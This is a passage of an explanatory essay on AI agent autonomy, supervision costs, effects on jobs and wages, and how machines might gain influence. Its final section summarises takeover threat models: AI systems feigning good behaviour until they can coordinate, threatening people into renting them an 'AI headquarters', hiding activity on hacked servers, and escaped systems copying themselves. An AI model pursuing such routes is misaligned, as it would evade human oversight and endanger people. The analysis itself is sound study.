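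Small errors of judgement could matter, because at least 64% of the work was at AL3, just below the level that counts as leading. If the evaluator wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks, about seven points of the 26% would be errors. Outsiders have no way to check for such errors. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let independent evaluators monitor the numbers.

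About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. That is far too many for people to approve each action, so software does most of the supervision. One automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Another checks completed work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

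An AI system can do a long task without much autonomy. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but people still direct it. If a person steps in twice during a six-hour task, at evenly spaced times, the agent works alone for only two hours at a stretch. A success rate can also include tasks that needed help. If 60% of tasks succeeded and half of those needed help, the agent would finish only 30% of its tasks unaided.

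Jarred Sumner's July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is another example of long autonomous work, this time outside research. Porting a program means rewriting it for another language or system. A port is unusually easy to check because the new version should behave like the old one.

Human attention has become the limit at Anthropic, much as one would expect from Gwern's argument about speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review was now the slowest part of software development there. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote.

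How long the agents wait for people is less clear. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* says waiting takes up about 80% of session time, while *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says it accounts for 80% of session delays. In an hour-long session, the first figure would mean about 48 minutes of waiting, while the second would mean only eight if delays took up ten minutes.

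These cases are weaker evidence about buyers than they look, because Anthropic and OpenAI are in a very different position from an insurer or a law firm. They don't pay the market price for their own models, they employ the people who understand those models best, and they gain from showing what the models can do.

### Does cheap checking explain the pattern?

One explanation is that buyers give AI more autonomy where they can easily check the results. Software fits this explanation. Pan and colleagues describe coding as a rare case in which automatic tests give quick feedback, and the only team they interviewed that let an agent explore freely had such tests. By contrast, the team working on insurance approvals might learn of a mistake only when someone lost money or a patient's treatment was delayed. Software engineering also accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's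 data, while no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

But software engineers also built these agents and were the first to use them, so they would probably lead even if the explanation were wrong. The concentration in software therefore only modestly supports the explanation.

Other results count against this explanation. In Anthropic's sample of actions by customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Complex work is presumably harder to check, so the explanation seems to predict more human involvement on complex tasks. The blog posts also count against it, because a post takes as long to read whichever product wrote it, yet users of Claude Code delegated much more.

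Simple arithmetic helps to explain the first of these results. Suppose a person checks an agent's work after every *k* steps, at a cost of *c* per check. The agent makes a mistake at each step with a small probability *p*, and each step it takes between the mistake and the next check costs *d* to redo. On average the mistake happens about halfway through, so

cost per step ≈ *c*/*k* + *p* × *d* × *k*/2

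The first part falls as checks become rarer and the second part rises. The total is lowest when

*k* = √(2*c* / (*p* × *d*))

| Mistakes | Cost of a check | Cost of each wasted step | Best number of steps between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step in 200 | $1 | $1 | 20 |
| 1 step in 200 | $0.25 | $1 | 10 |
| 1 step in 800 | $1 | $1 | 40 |
| 1 step in 200 | $1 | $16 | 5 |

When checking an agent's work takes less time, the buyer should check more often and so give the agent less autonomy. This fits the figures of 87% and 67%, since approving a one-line edit takes a moment, while approving every step of building a compiler would take days. Anthropic gives a similar explanation and adds that complex tasks may come from more experienced users, who delegate more anyway.

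Automatic checks have the opposite effect. Suppose tests catch three quarters of the mistakes and the agent fixes those before anyone looks. The rate of remaining mistakes falls from one step in 200 to one in 800, and the best interval between human checks doubles from 20 steps to 40. So a narrower version of the explanation works better, which is that buyers give AI more autonomy where software can check the results without a person. This version fits both Anthropic's 30,000 agents and the reluctance of the 12 software companies, whose tests could not establish that a program did what they wanted.

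Easy human checking could also increase the use of AI while reducing its autonomy. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026) that whether Claude's research summaries are worth anything depends on the user's ability to evaluate them. A user who can judge a summary in five minutes may buy a system that someone else would avoid, and then supervise it closely.

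How much harm a mistake could do also matters. In Anthropic's data, agents that monitored the health of computer systems were among the most autonomous, with an average score of 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. People may leave the monitoring agents alone because little can go wrong, even if nobody has a good way to check their work.

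The narrower explanation would look weaker if long unsupervised runs became common in law, medicine or finance while software still couldn't check the results. It would also look weaker if companies limited coding agents to short runs even on tasks where tests can fully check the work. The published data can't show whether either is happening because they don't record how good the available checks are for each task.

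### Weak demand or unreliable systems

A limit of ten steps could mean that buyers don't want more autonomy, or that they would pay for more if the system made fewer mistakes. In the table above, an agent that made a tenth as many mistakes could go about three times as long between checks, even if the buyer's preferences stayed the same. Pan and colleagues' interviews support the second explanation, since the teams gave unreliability as a reason for their limits. But Pan and colleagues also think human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice.

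The usage data point partly the other way. Anthropic argues that its models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, because the longest runs grew steadily between October and January instead of jumping whenever a better model came out. It also cites an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, in tests where mistakes have no consequences. A firm that needs 99% of its invoices to be right has good reason to allow much less autonomy. The Decoder also reports that, in data from November 2025, Claude saved people more time on complex tasks but failed at them more often.

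Wider adoption of agents wouldn't settle whether autonomy is profitable either. If many more companies started using agents within a year but the share reporting any effect of AI on their profits stayed the same, autonomy could still be profitable. Profits may follow with a delay, and the share would not change if companies that already saw an effect now saw a larger one. The new agents might also have little autonomy, for example if each of them stopped after five steps.

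The clearest test would be to give the same users a more reliable system for the same work, at the same price, and see whether they let it run for longer. The closest evidence is Anthropic's data on its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that users had given the system less autonomy because it was unreliable, at least among people who build AI. However, the staff also gained practice during this period and may have changed what they asked it to do.

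## Whether machines worth a wage put people out of work

If AI agents became reliable enough to work without much checking, employers could replace people in many more jobs. How many people would lose their jobs or earn less also depends on what the machines cost, how much more customers buy when prices fall, and what other work people can do.

### Why a cheaper machine may displace fewer people

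Suppose the staff of a translation agency spend one hour translating each document and another hour going through it with the client. A machine then takes over the translating, which halves the human work in each document. The agency now needs as many staff as before only if it sells twice as many documents.

Its sales depend on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. If the machine costs *m* dollars per document, the agency passes all its savings on to customers, and the elasticity is *e*, then

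human hours after ÷ human hours before = ½ × (40 / (20 + *m*))^*e*

| Machine's cost per document | Hours left if *e* = 0.5 | Hours left if *e* = 1 | Hours left if *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $10 | 58% | 67% | 89% |
| $1 | 69% | 95% | 181% |

The agency cuts the most jobs when the machine costs exactly as much as the translator. The machine then saves the agency nothing, so the price stays the same and customers buy no more than before. A machine that costs $1 lets the agency nearly halve its price, and if customers buy enough extra translations, the agency ends up with more staff than before. Some translators may still be worse off, because the extra work is talking to clients and not everyone who translates well can do that.

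The result depends on whether people still do the second hour of work, the client meetings. If a machine takes over the meetings too, the human hours fall to zero, however many documents the agency sells.

### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a widely used model of these effects for a whole economy. It treats production as a large collection of tasks, each of which goes to people or machines. When machines take over a task, workers receive a smaller share of the value of output. This is the *displacement effect*. But output also becomes cheaper to produce, so the economy makes more of it and needs more of the tasks that people still do, which is the *productivity effect*. Finally, new tasks may appear that people do better than machines, and these raise the workers' share again. The total that workers earn is

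total pay = workers' share × output

If output is 100 and workers receive 60% of it, their total pay is 60. If automation cuts their share to 50%, output has to rise by 20% to keep their pay at 60. If output rises by only 10%, their pay falls to 55. New tasks that bring their share back up to 55% would then raise their pay to 60.5.

The displacement effect outweighs the productivity effect when machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace. Large savings reverse this when they greatly increase demand for work that machines can't do. New tasks make up for the losses only if they appear quickly enough and people are better at them than machines are. Farm workers' descendants found other work because a combine harvester couldn't do it, but a machine with enough cognitive breadth might be able to do a new task as soon as somebody thought of it.

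*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. It uses American census records since 1978 to compare employment in existing firms with employment in firms that entered later. Each group of new firms kept about 80% of its initial jobs, so the new work was fairly lasting. If AI follows the same pattern, early employment data will make AI's effect on workers look worse than it turns out to be.

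### A ceiling on wages

Prices also limit what a person can earn by doing the same work as a machine. Suppose a machine writes 10 reports an hour, a person writes 2, and customers don't care who wrote them. Nobody will pay the person more per report than the machine charges, so

highest hourly wage = (person's reports per hour ÷ machine's reports per hour) × machine's hourly cost

If the machine costs $5 an hour, a report costs $0.50 and the person can earn at most $1 an hour. If computing power is so scarce that the machine rents for $500 an hour, a report costs $50 and the person can earn at most $100 an hour. The abilities of the person and the machine are the same in both cases. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the same kind of limit set the wage of the person whose knowledge matched the AI's.

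The ceiling could fall quickly. If costs fell tenfold each year, the upper end of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for language models, a report that costs $100 to write by machine would cost $1 two years later. The cost would fall more slowly, or even rise, if demand for computing power grew faster than companies could build chips and power stations.

### Comparative advantage

Some economists argue that people will always have work, even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine is 5 times as fast as a person at writing reports and 100 times as fast at checking tax returns. The person has a *comparative advantage* in reports, which means that for each report she writes, she gives up checking fewer tax returns than the machine would.

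If she spends an hour writing 2 reports, she frees the machine for 12 minutes, in which it can check 20 tax returns. She could have checked only one herself in that hour. The machine's owner gains by leaving some reports to her, as long as the machine has other valuable work to do and her pay for the hour is less than the value of those 12 minutes.

This argument shows that some work can remain, but not that the work pays enough to live on. Her hourly wage can't exceed the price of twelve minutes of the machine's time, which is $100 when the machine rents for $500 an hour and $1 when it rents for $5. If she needs $60 a day and can work for ten hours, the machine has to rent for at least $30 an hour for her to support herself. Even $1 an hour might be too much for an employer who also has to provide a desk and supervise her. A minimum wage could also rule out the job.

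However, a low wage might buy more than it does today. At the ceiling, an hour's pay always buys 2 reports, as many as she can write in that time, and it also buys 20 tax returns. Cheap machines would let her buy more of the goods that machines produce far better than she can. But housing takes land, and she would have to compete for that with people who own machines, so her wage might buy plenty of software and almost no housing.

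### When machines can do nearly all work

General replacement would put this ceiling on most jobs at once. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled how wages might change during that transition. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the result as a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and the accumulation of machines and other capital, which raises the value of the tasks that people still do.

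A much simpler economy than theirs shows how this works. Every product takes ten different tasks, and one person or one machine can do one task a day. The economy has 100 people, who can do any task, and machines that can do only some. In a competitive market, a worker earns roughly what one more worker would add to output.

| Tasks machines can do | Number of machines | Products per day | Added by one more person |
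|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 150 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 9 of 10 | 150 | 25 | 0.1 |
| 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 1,000 | 110 | 0.1 |

At first, people have to do five tasks for every product, so they can finish only 20 products a day and 50 machines stand idle. When machines become able to do four more tasks, there aren't enough machines for all that work, so three quarters of the people end up doing the same tasks as the machines. Output rises, but one more person adds no more to it than one more machine would, and the wage falls by half.

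After the economy builds 850 more machines, people become scarce again because each product still requires one task that only people can do. The wage is then ten times as high. If machines can do that task too, output rises by another 10% and the wage falls by 90%.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages and the returns to capital rise roughly together. In two others, machines become able to do everything, within 20 years in one and within 5 in the other. Wages collapse in both before automation is complete, after about three years in the faster one. In the fourth, a burst of automation causes a similar collapse, but automation then slows and wages recover as capital accumulates. Korinek and Suh assume the speed of automation in each scenario, so the simulations don't show how likely each one is.

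The table shows that "nearly all paid work" can mean very different outcomes for workers. In the third row, machines can do nine tenths of the tasks and wages are at their highest. But wages are that high only because nobody can make the product without the last task, which people still do.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) doubts that people would keep such a task forever. He supposes that computers can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and models what happens as that power grows. He separates *bottleneck* work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from *supplementary* work, which is not. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, which is the ceiling from the report-writing example. Benzell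 and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument that even a superior machine would gain by leaving some work to people.

Restrepo also finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero. This can happen without wages falling. Suppose 100 workers each produce as much as 2 computers. The workers produce half of all output when there are 200 computers and 1% when there are 19,800, but each worker still produces as much as before and could earn the same. Wages would fall if better software allowed one computer, rather than two, to do a worker's job.

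As Fortune (2026) describes the argument, people would keep much of their present work because it isn't important enough to automate, not because they are good at it. That wouldn't protect them from low pay. The paper also describes where the economy would end up rather than how it would get there. In a formal discussion, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note that its striking predictions are about a world with abundant computing power.

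### Work that people may want other people to do

The ceiling applies only if buyers accept the machine's work as a substitute, and they may reject it because a machine did it. Chess programs have long beaten the best human players, yet audiences still prefer to watch people play. A dying person may want the company of a human who can feel sympathy, and many people think a human should decide whether to send somebody to prison.

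Work that people want other people to do could support high wages or very low ones. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. Machines then raise national income to 1,000 and do everything except that work. Workers now receive 100 if buyers spend 10% of their income on it, but only 20 if they spend 2%. The money might also go to a few famous performers, as it mostly does in professional sport.

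These preferences may weaken as machines improve. A patient who prefers a human doctor might change her mind if the machine missed far fewer cancers. The moral objection to a machine judge is more lasting for people who care who makes the decision, not just how good it is. But work that people want humans to do could replace the income from all other work only if there were a lot of it or people paid a lot for it.

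### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already displacing people comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month at companies that use ADP for payroll. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect, then compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

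They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

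Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work. This fits the distinction between machines that substitute for workers and machines that complement them.

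The 19% compares young workers' employment in exposed jobs with their employment in less exposed ones, so it counts a move between the two groups twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. If each group had 1,000 young workers and 10 moved from exposed to less exposed jobs, the gap would be 2% even though nobody was out of work. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs disappeared because of AI. Total employment for this age group fell by 1.9% in the sample.

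Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't estimated the effect of AI. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so they checked whether some of those differences could explain the gap. The figures below compare employment growth for young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Differences taken into account | Gap in percentage points |
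|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The last estimate is uncertain enough that the true gap could be zero. Most of the reduction comes from adjusting for education, and that adjustment is hard to interpret. If the pandemic left young graduates less prepared, for example, their education could explain the gap instead. But if language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

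The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. From 2022 to 2024, it was 2.2 points in the survey, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The Census Bureau changed how it weighted the survey in 2024, so comparing years is difficult. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. Still, the payroll sample has few very small firms, so it could miss young people who found work at new ones.

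### Remote work as a rival explanation

Employers may be hiring fewer beginners because of remote work. People who work from home are harder to teach and supervise, and beginners need the most teaching. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this explanation with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

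The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because they affect many of the same jobs. Software developers rank near the top in exposure to both, and electricians near the bottom. Across occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical. Suppose only remote work matters, and a given increase in exposure to it cuts the junior share of hiring by 5 percentage points. In a study that looked only at AI, a similar increase in AI exposure would appear to cut that share by roughly 0.77 × 5, or almost 4 points, even though AI had no effect.

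When Lambert and Schindler analyzed exposure to AI and to remote work separately, a large difference in either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 also went on to hire relatively fewer beginners.

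Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could on their own data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline after they controlled for remote work. They suspect the datasets explain the disagreement. Their study uses payroll records and identifies young workers by age, while the other uses online profiles and job advertisements and classifies jobs by seniority. The payroll data also show slower growth for exposed young workers in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work probably can't explain.

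The timing suggests that AI is not the only cause of the decline in junior hiring. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in the newsletter Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming points out that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. But the gap in the payroll data has kept widening into 2026, so AI may be prolonging a decline that began for another reason. Deming suggests that remote work made it easier for AI to take over routine junior tasks by separating them from the rest of office life. If he is right, the remote work and AI explanations partly overlap.

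Graduate unemployment doesn't settle the question either. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) puts unemployment among recent American graduates at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, and underemployment at 42%. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in graduates' unemployment relative to others. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to AI, and concludes that AI probably isn't the main cause. This is reasonable evidence of a wider slump, but AI could still have had an additional effect. In the payroll data, even among occupations that few graduates enter, those more exposed to AI did worse.

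### An experiment with managers

Rost and Stephany avoided confounded causes by running an experiment. They asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra staff. They randomly assigned some managers to read that the work was standardised and others to read that it required judgement and independent problem-solving. The managers then rated how willing they would be to use AI instead of hiring a beginner.

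Managers who read about the complex work were 0.54 points less willing on a five-point scale. They also thought human oversight mattered slightly more. The managers were randomly assigned to the descriptions, so the description must have caused the difference, apart from random error. But they were answering a questionnaire, and might behave differently with a real vacancy and a real budget.

Before the experiment, the managers also said they expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced workers over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to supervise the AI. So even if AI makes experience relatively more valuable, these firms don't expect to hire more people who have it.

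### More code, but little more software

Software is a good place to look for the productivity effect, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers. Autocomplete raised the number of changes developers made to their code by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

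The number of finished releases rose much less, by 20% according to LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) and by 30% according to a September 2026 summary from MIT Sloan. The number of new apps in app stores rose moderately, but total app use didn't increase.

Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which makes the two strong complements. To see what this implies, suppose code and the human work around it, such as testing and deciding what to build, start out equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25,

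output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code rises by 180% and the human work stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by at most 26%. A company that wanted many more releases would therefore need more people, or machines that could take over the rest of their work.

This design follows individual developers before and after they adopt a tool, so it gives better evidence of cause than a comparison between occupations. But someone may start using an agent just as a busy project begins. The design also measures output rather than employment. If the extra apps don't attract more use, companies may not earn enough from them to keep all their current staff.

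### What firms report

Surveys of firms differ widely on how common AI use is. In the Census Bureau's survey, 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reports a figure of 11% by late 2025, but that estimate gives more weight to firms with more employees, so the two aren't directly comparable. Both come from a narrow question about whether the firm had used AI in producing goods and services in the past two weeks. The bureau changed the question in November 2025, so later results can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

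Broader questions produce much higher figures. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia from around the end of 2025. Some form of AI was in use at 69% of the firms. More than 90% said that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years, and on average they expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 American small-business owners who had taken the bank's training programme. Of those using AI, 84% had not changed their workforce because of it, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some.

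Adoption figures alone can't show how AI affects jobs, since a firm may use it to replace workers, to help them, or for something trivial. The answers about employment are more relevant, but they depend on managers knowing what they would have done without AI. A manager can easily remember dismissing someone but may not notice that she would otherwise have advertised for another junior analyst.

The surveys are also compatible with a real decline for young workers. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. Even if the whole 19% gap were lost jobs and AI had caused all of it, the loss would be about 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19, or roughly 1% of employment. Most firms could easily miss a loss of that size spread over more than three years.

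## From economic worth to influence

Machines could take over much of people's work without gaining any power from it. A draught horse might be worth more to a farm than a hired hand, and a large oil field can earn more than most companies, but their owners make all the decisions. So anyone who expects valuable machines to shape the future has to explain how those machines would gain influence.

### From producing value to making decisions

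Work often gives people influence in four steps. A nurse *produces* value by treating patients. She *captures* part of that value as her salary. The salary lets her *control resources*, such as savings, which help her *determine decisions*, for example when she pays for a campaign to keep the local school open.

A machine usually isn't paid for the work it does. Suppose a program does legal work worth $100,000 a year to a law firm and costs $10,000 a year to run. If only one company sells such a program, it can charge close to $100,000 and keep most of the $90,000 difference. If many companies sell one, competition pushes the price towards $10,000 and the law firm keeps the difference, unless it has to pass the savings on to its own clients. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes the distribution of gains from automation as a hard economic question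 because it depends on elasticities in several markets. In all these cases, the program gets the electricity it runs on but no money to spend on anything else.

Grace made a similar point in 2022 about the idea that AI systems would slowly take control because they are better at work than people. She expected them to sell their thinking in the economy instead of keeping a private stock of inventions, much as households sell their labour instead of developing their own technology. Owners probably won't need to pay a machine wages to motivate it, so they would keep the earnings. The machine would gain influence only if it could use its work to further its own aims. For instance, a program that writes advertisements might word them to promote those aims as well as the product.

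However, people often control resources that they don't own, and so could machines.

| | Keeps its earnings | Controls resources | Makes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draught horse | No | No | No |
| Oil field | No | No | No |
| Nurse | Yes | Her savings | How to use her money and her vote |
| Pension fund manager | Only her salary | Other people's savings | Which companies get investment |
| AI agent with an advertising budget | No | The budget | Which advertisements people see |

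Much like the fund manager, the AI agent in the last row owns none of the money but decides where it goes. A machine whose earnings go to its owner can't gain influence through savings, but it can gain influence through delegation. How much influence it gains this way depends on its autonomy and on what people put it in charge of. Its price matters only if expensive machines tend to get more important responsibilities.

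### Whether an AI agent can own property

People and companies can own property and enforce contracts partly because the law can identify them. States register births, and a company has to register before it can sue. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that no such system exists for AI agents, and discuss two ways to create one.

The first is to register each agent to a person or company that is legally accountable for everything it does. The agent would own nothing. But few legal systems hold people liable for things they couldn't foresee or prevent. People are also usually liable for what a representative does only if the representative had, or seemed to have, the authority to do it. If an agent is told to "go and make a million dollars", it is hard to tell which actions fall outside its authority.

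The second is to make the agent a legal person, as the law does with companies, so that anyone it harmed could sue it. Suing a defendant with no money is of little use, so the agent would need to own and control assets that a court could seize. A reform meant to make machines accountable would therefore also let them capture value and control resources, which ordinary machines can't do.

*How to Count AIs* proposes a middle option called an "A-corp", a company with a human owner and an AI that acts through it. The paper considers the objection that A-corps would speed up the transfer of power from people to machines, and replies that the returns from automation will flow somewhere in any case. It adds that an owner has no natural reason to let the company's assets serve an AI's private goals. That gives some protection, but only while the owner can tell how the company spends its money. If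 Catalini and colleagues are right that checking will become the main constraint, many owners may be unable to tell.

Machines could even end up with most of an economy's output without owning anything. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines each make more than one copy of themselves, and buyers can't always tell them from the rest. In every stable outcome of the model, machines produce only more machines, and people's consumption falls to zero.

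A small difference in copying rates can have this effect. Suppose 999 machines in 1,000 make exactly one replacement each before they wear out, and the remaining one makes 1.1 on average. The fast-copying kind makes up about 10% of all machines after 50 generations and about 93% after 100. The machines need no agency to spread this way, just as weeds need none to take over a garden. But owners who received fewer and fewer goods would have a strong reason to improve their inspections. The model shows what could happen if inspection never became good enough to stop the spread.

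### Whether intelligence brings control

Many people who worry about AI pay little attention to ownership because they expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to get power by some means. They argue that people dominate other animals because people are more intelligent, so a machine more intelligent than people would dominate people.

Grace doubted this explanation of human success. She compared a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American has more power because his society has shared and saved up its discoveries, and his own intelligence has little to do with it. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine slightly more intelligent than any human would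 therefore probably get a larger share of what society already has, if people let it, but it probably wouldn't invent a better technology by itself.

Intelligence doesn't seem to bring much control within a society either. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of control over them. Grace thinks people differ in ability more than they appear to, in reply to the objection that they are too similar for this to tell us much about machines. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while the gap between an amateur and someone making random moves may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800. But this reply only addresses the size of the differences in skill, and much larger differences could still bring power where small ones don't.

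The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a related distinction between capability and power in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A system's power is its ability to change its environment, and they argue that people can limit this even as the system becomes more capable. They also expect organisations to let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones.

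That precaution would catch a system that makes mistakes, but it would work less well on one that behaves well only until it has enough power to stop. Karnofsky describes such a scenario in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. The AI systems mostly do as they are told, so people keep giving them more to do, while the systems wait for an opportunity to act together. A good record on small tasks would then be weak evidence of what they would do with large ones.

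Grace's examples are also all about individuals. She accepted that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and coordinating with each other, the abilities she thinks made human societies powerful. In her view, much depends on how much thinking the machines do in total. AI systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

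### How many copies a company could run

Karnofsky tried to estimate that total. He argued that AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people, because there could be so many copies of it. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained its first human-level system already has enough computers to run an enormous number of copies.

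His figures are in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. He assumed that training would take 10^30 of them and that each copy would use 10^14 per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so

years of AI work = 10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^8

The computing power used to create one system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is equal to about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people, and all the copies would belong to one company. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number could reach billions.

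The result is sensitive to two uncertain numbers. They came from a report that estimated AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the brain.

| Assumptions | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 320 million |
| Each copy needs ten times as much computing | 32 million |
| Training needs a tenth as much computing | 32 million |
| Both changes | 3 million |

The first change is plausible because Karnofsky's figure for running a copy was only a tenth of the report's central estimate. But he chose his numbers for a world in which such AI arrives early, by about 2036, and said the report's central estimates together would give more copies.

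The argument also makes a less obvious assumption, that machines can match people at far below human cost. If the training run cost $100 billion, the same computing would run each copy for about $300 a year. If each copy instead cost $50,000 a year, roughly as much as a worker, $100 billion would pay for only two million of them. A company whose machines cost as much as human workers could afford no more machines than employees.

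So many copies might also not have enough useful work to do. New medicines need clinical trials and new machines need factories, and neither speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. Software has a similar limit, since Demirer and colleagues found that far more code led to only modestly more releases. If such limits hold the copies back, the copies will earn less and their number will grow more slowly. For comparison, the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform in August were about one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million, and they weren't equivalent to 30,000 people.

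Even a huge number of copies would have little influence if people could switch them off. Karnofsky thinks the copies would therefore need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could operate safely. They might persuade or threaten people into renting it for them. It would then officially be human property, and the authorities would find it hard to recognise as a danger. Or the copies might exploit security holes in a company's servers and make their activity look like ordinary work. A copy could also sign an agreement digitally and pay by bank transfer. On this account, denying machines legal personhood would hinder the copies but not stop them.

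Keeping the number of copies low might not help either. If the world had plenty of spare computers and few AI systems running on them, a single escaped system could copy itself onto rented or hacked machines with little competition.

Karnofsky's argument depends on something close to general replacement, at least for work that people can do remotely from a computer. It also depends on the copies having a great deal of agency. He assumes that they want to overpower humanity and will cooperate to do it, and he leaves the reasons for another occasion. Without such shared goals, 300 million copies that answer tax questions would only be providing a service on a very large scale.

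### When power goes to the owners

Machines with no goals could still change which people have power. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that people have bargaining power when others can't produce without them, and lose it when machines become good substitutes for their work.

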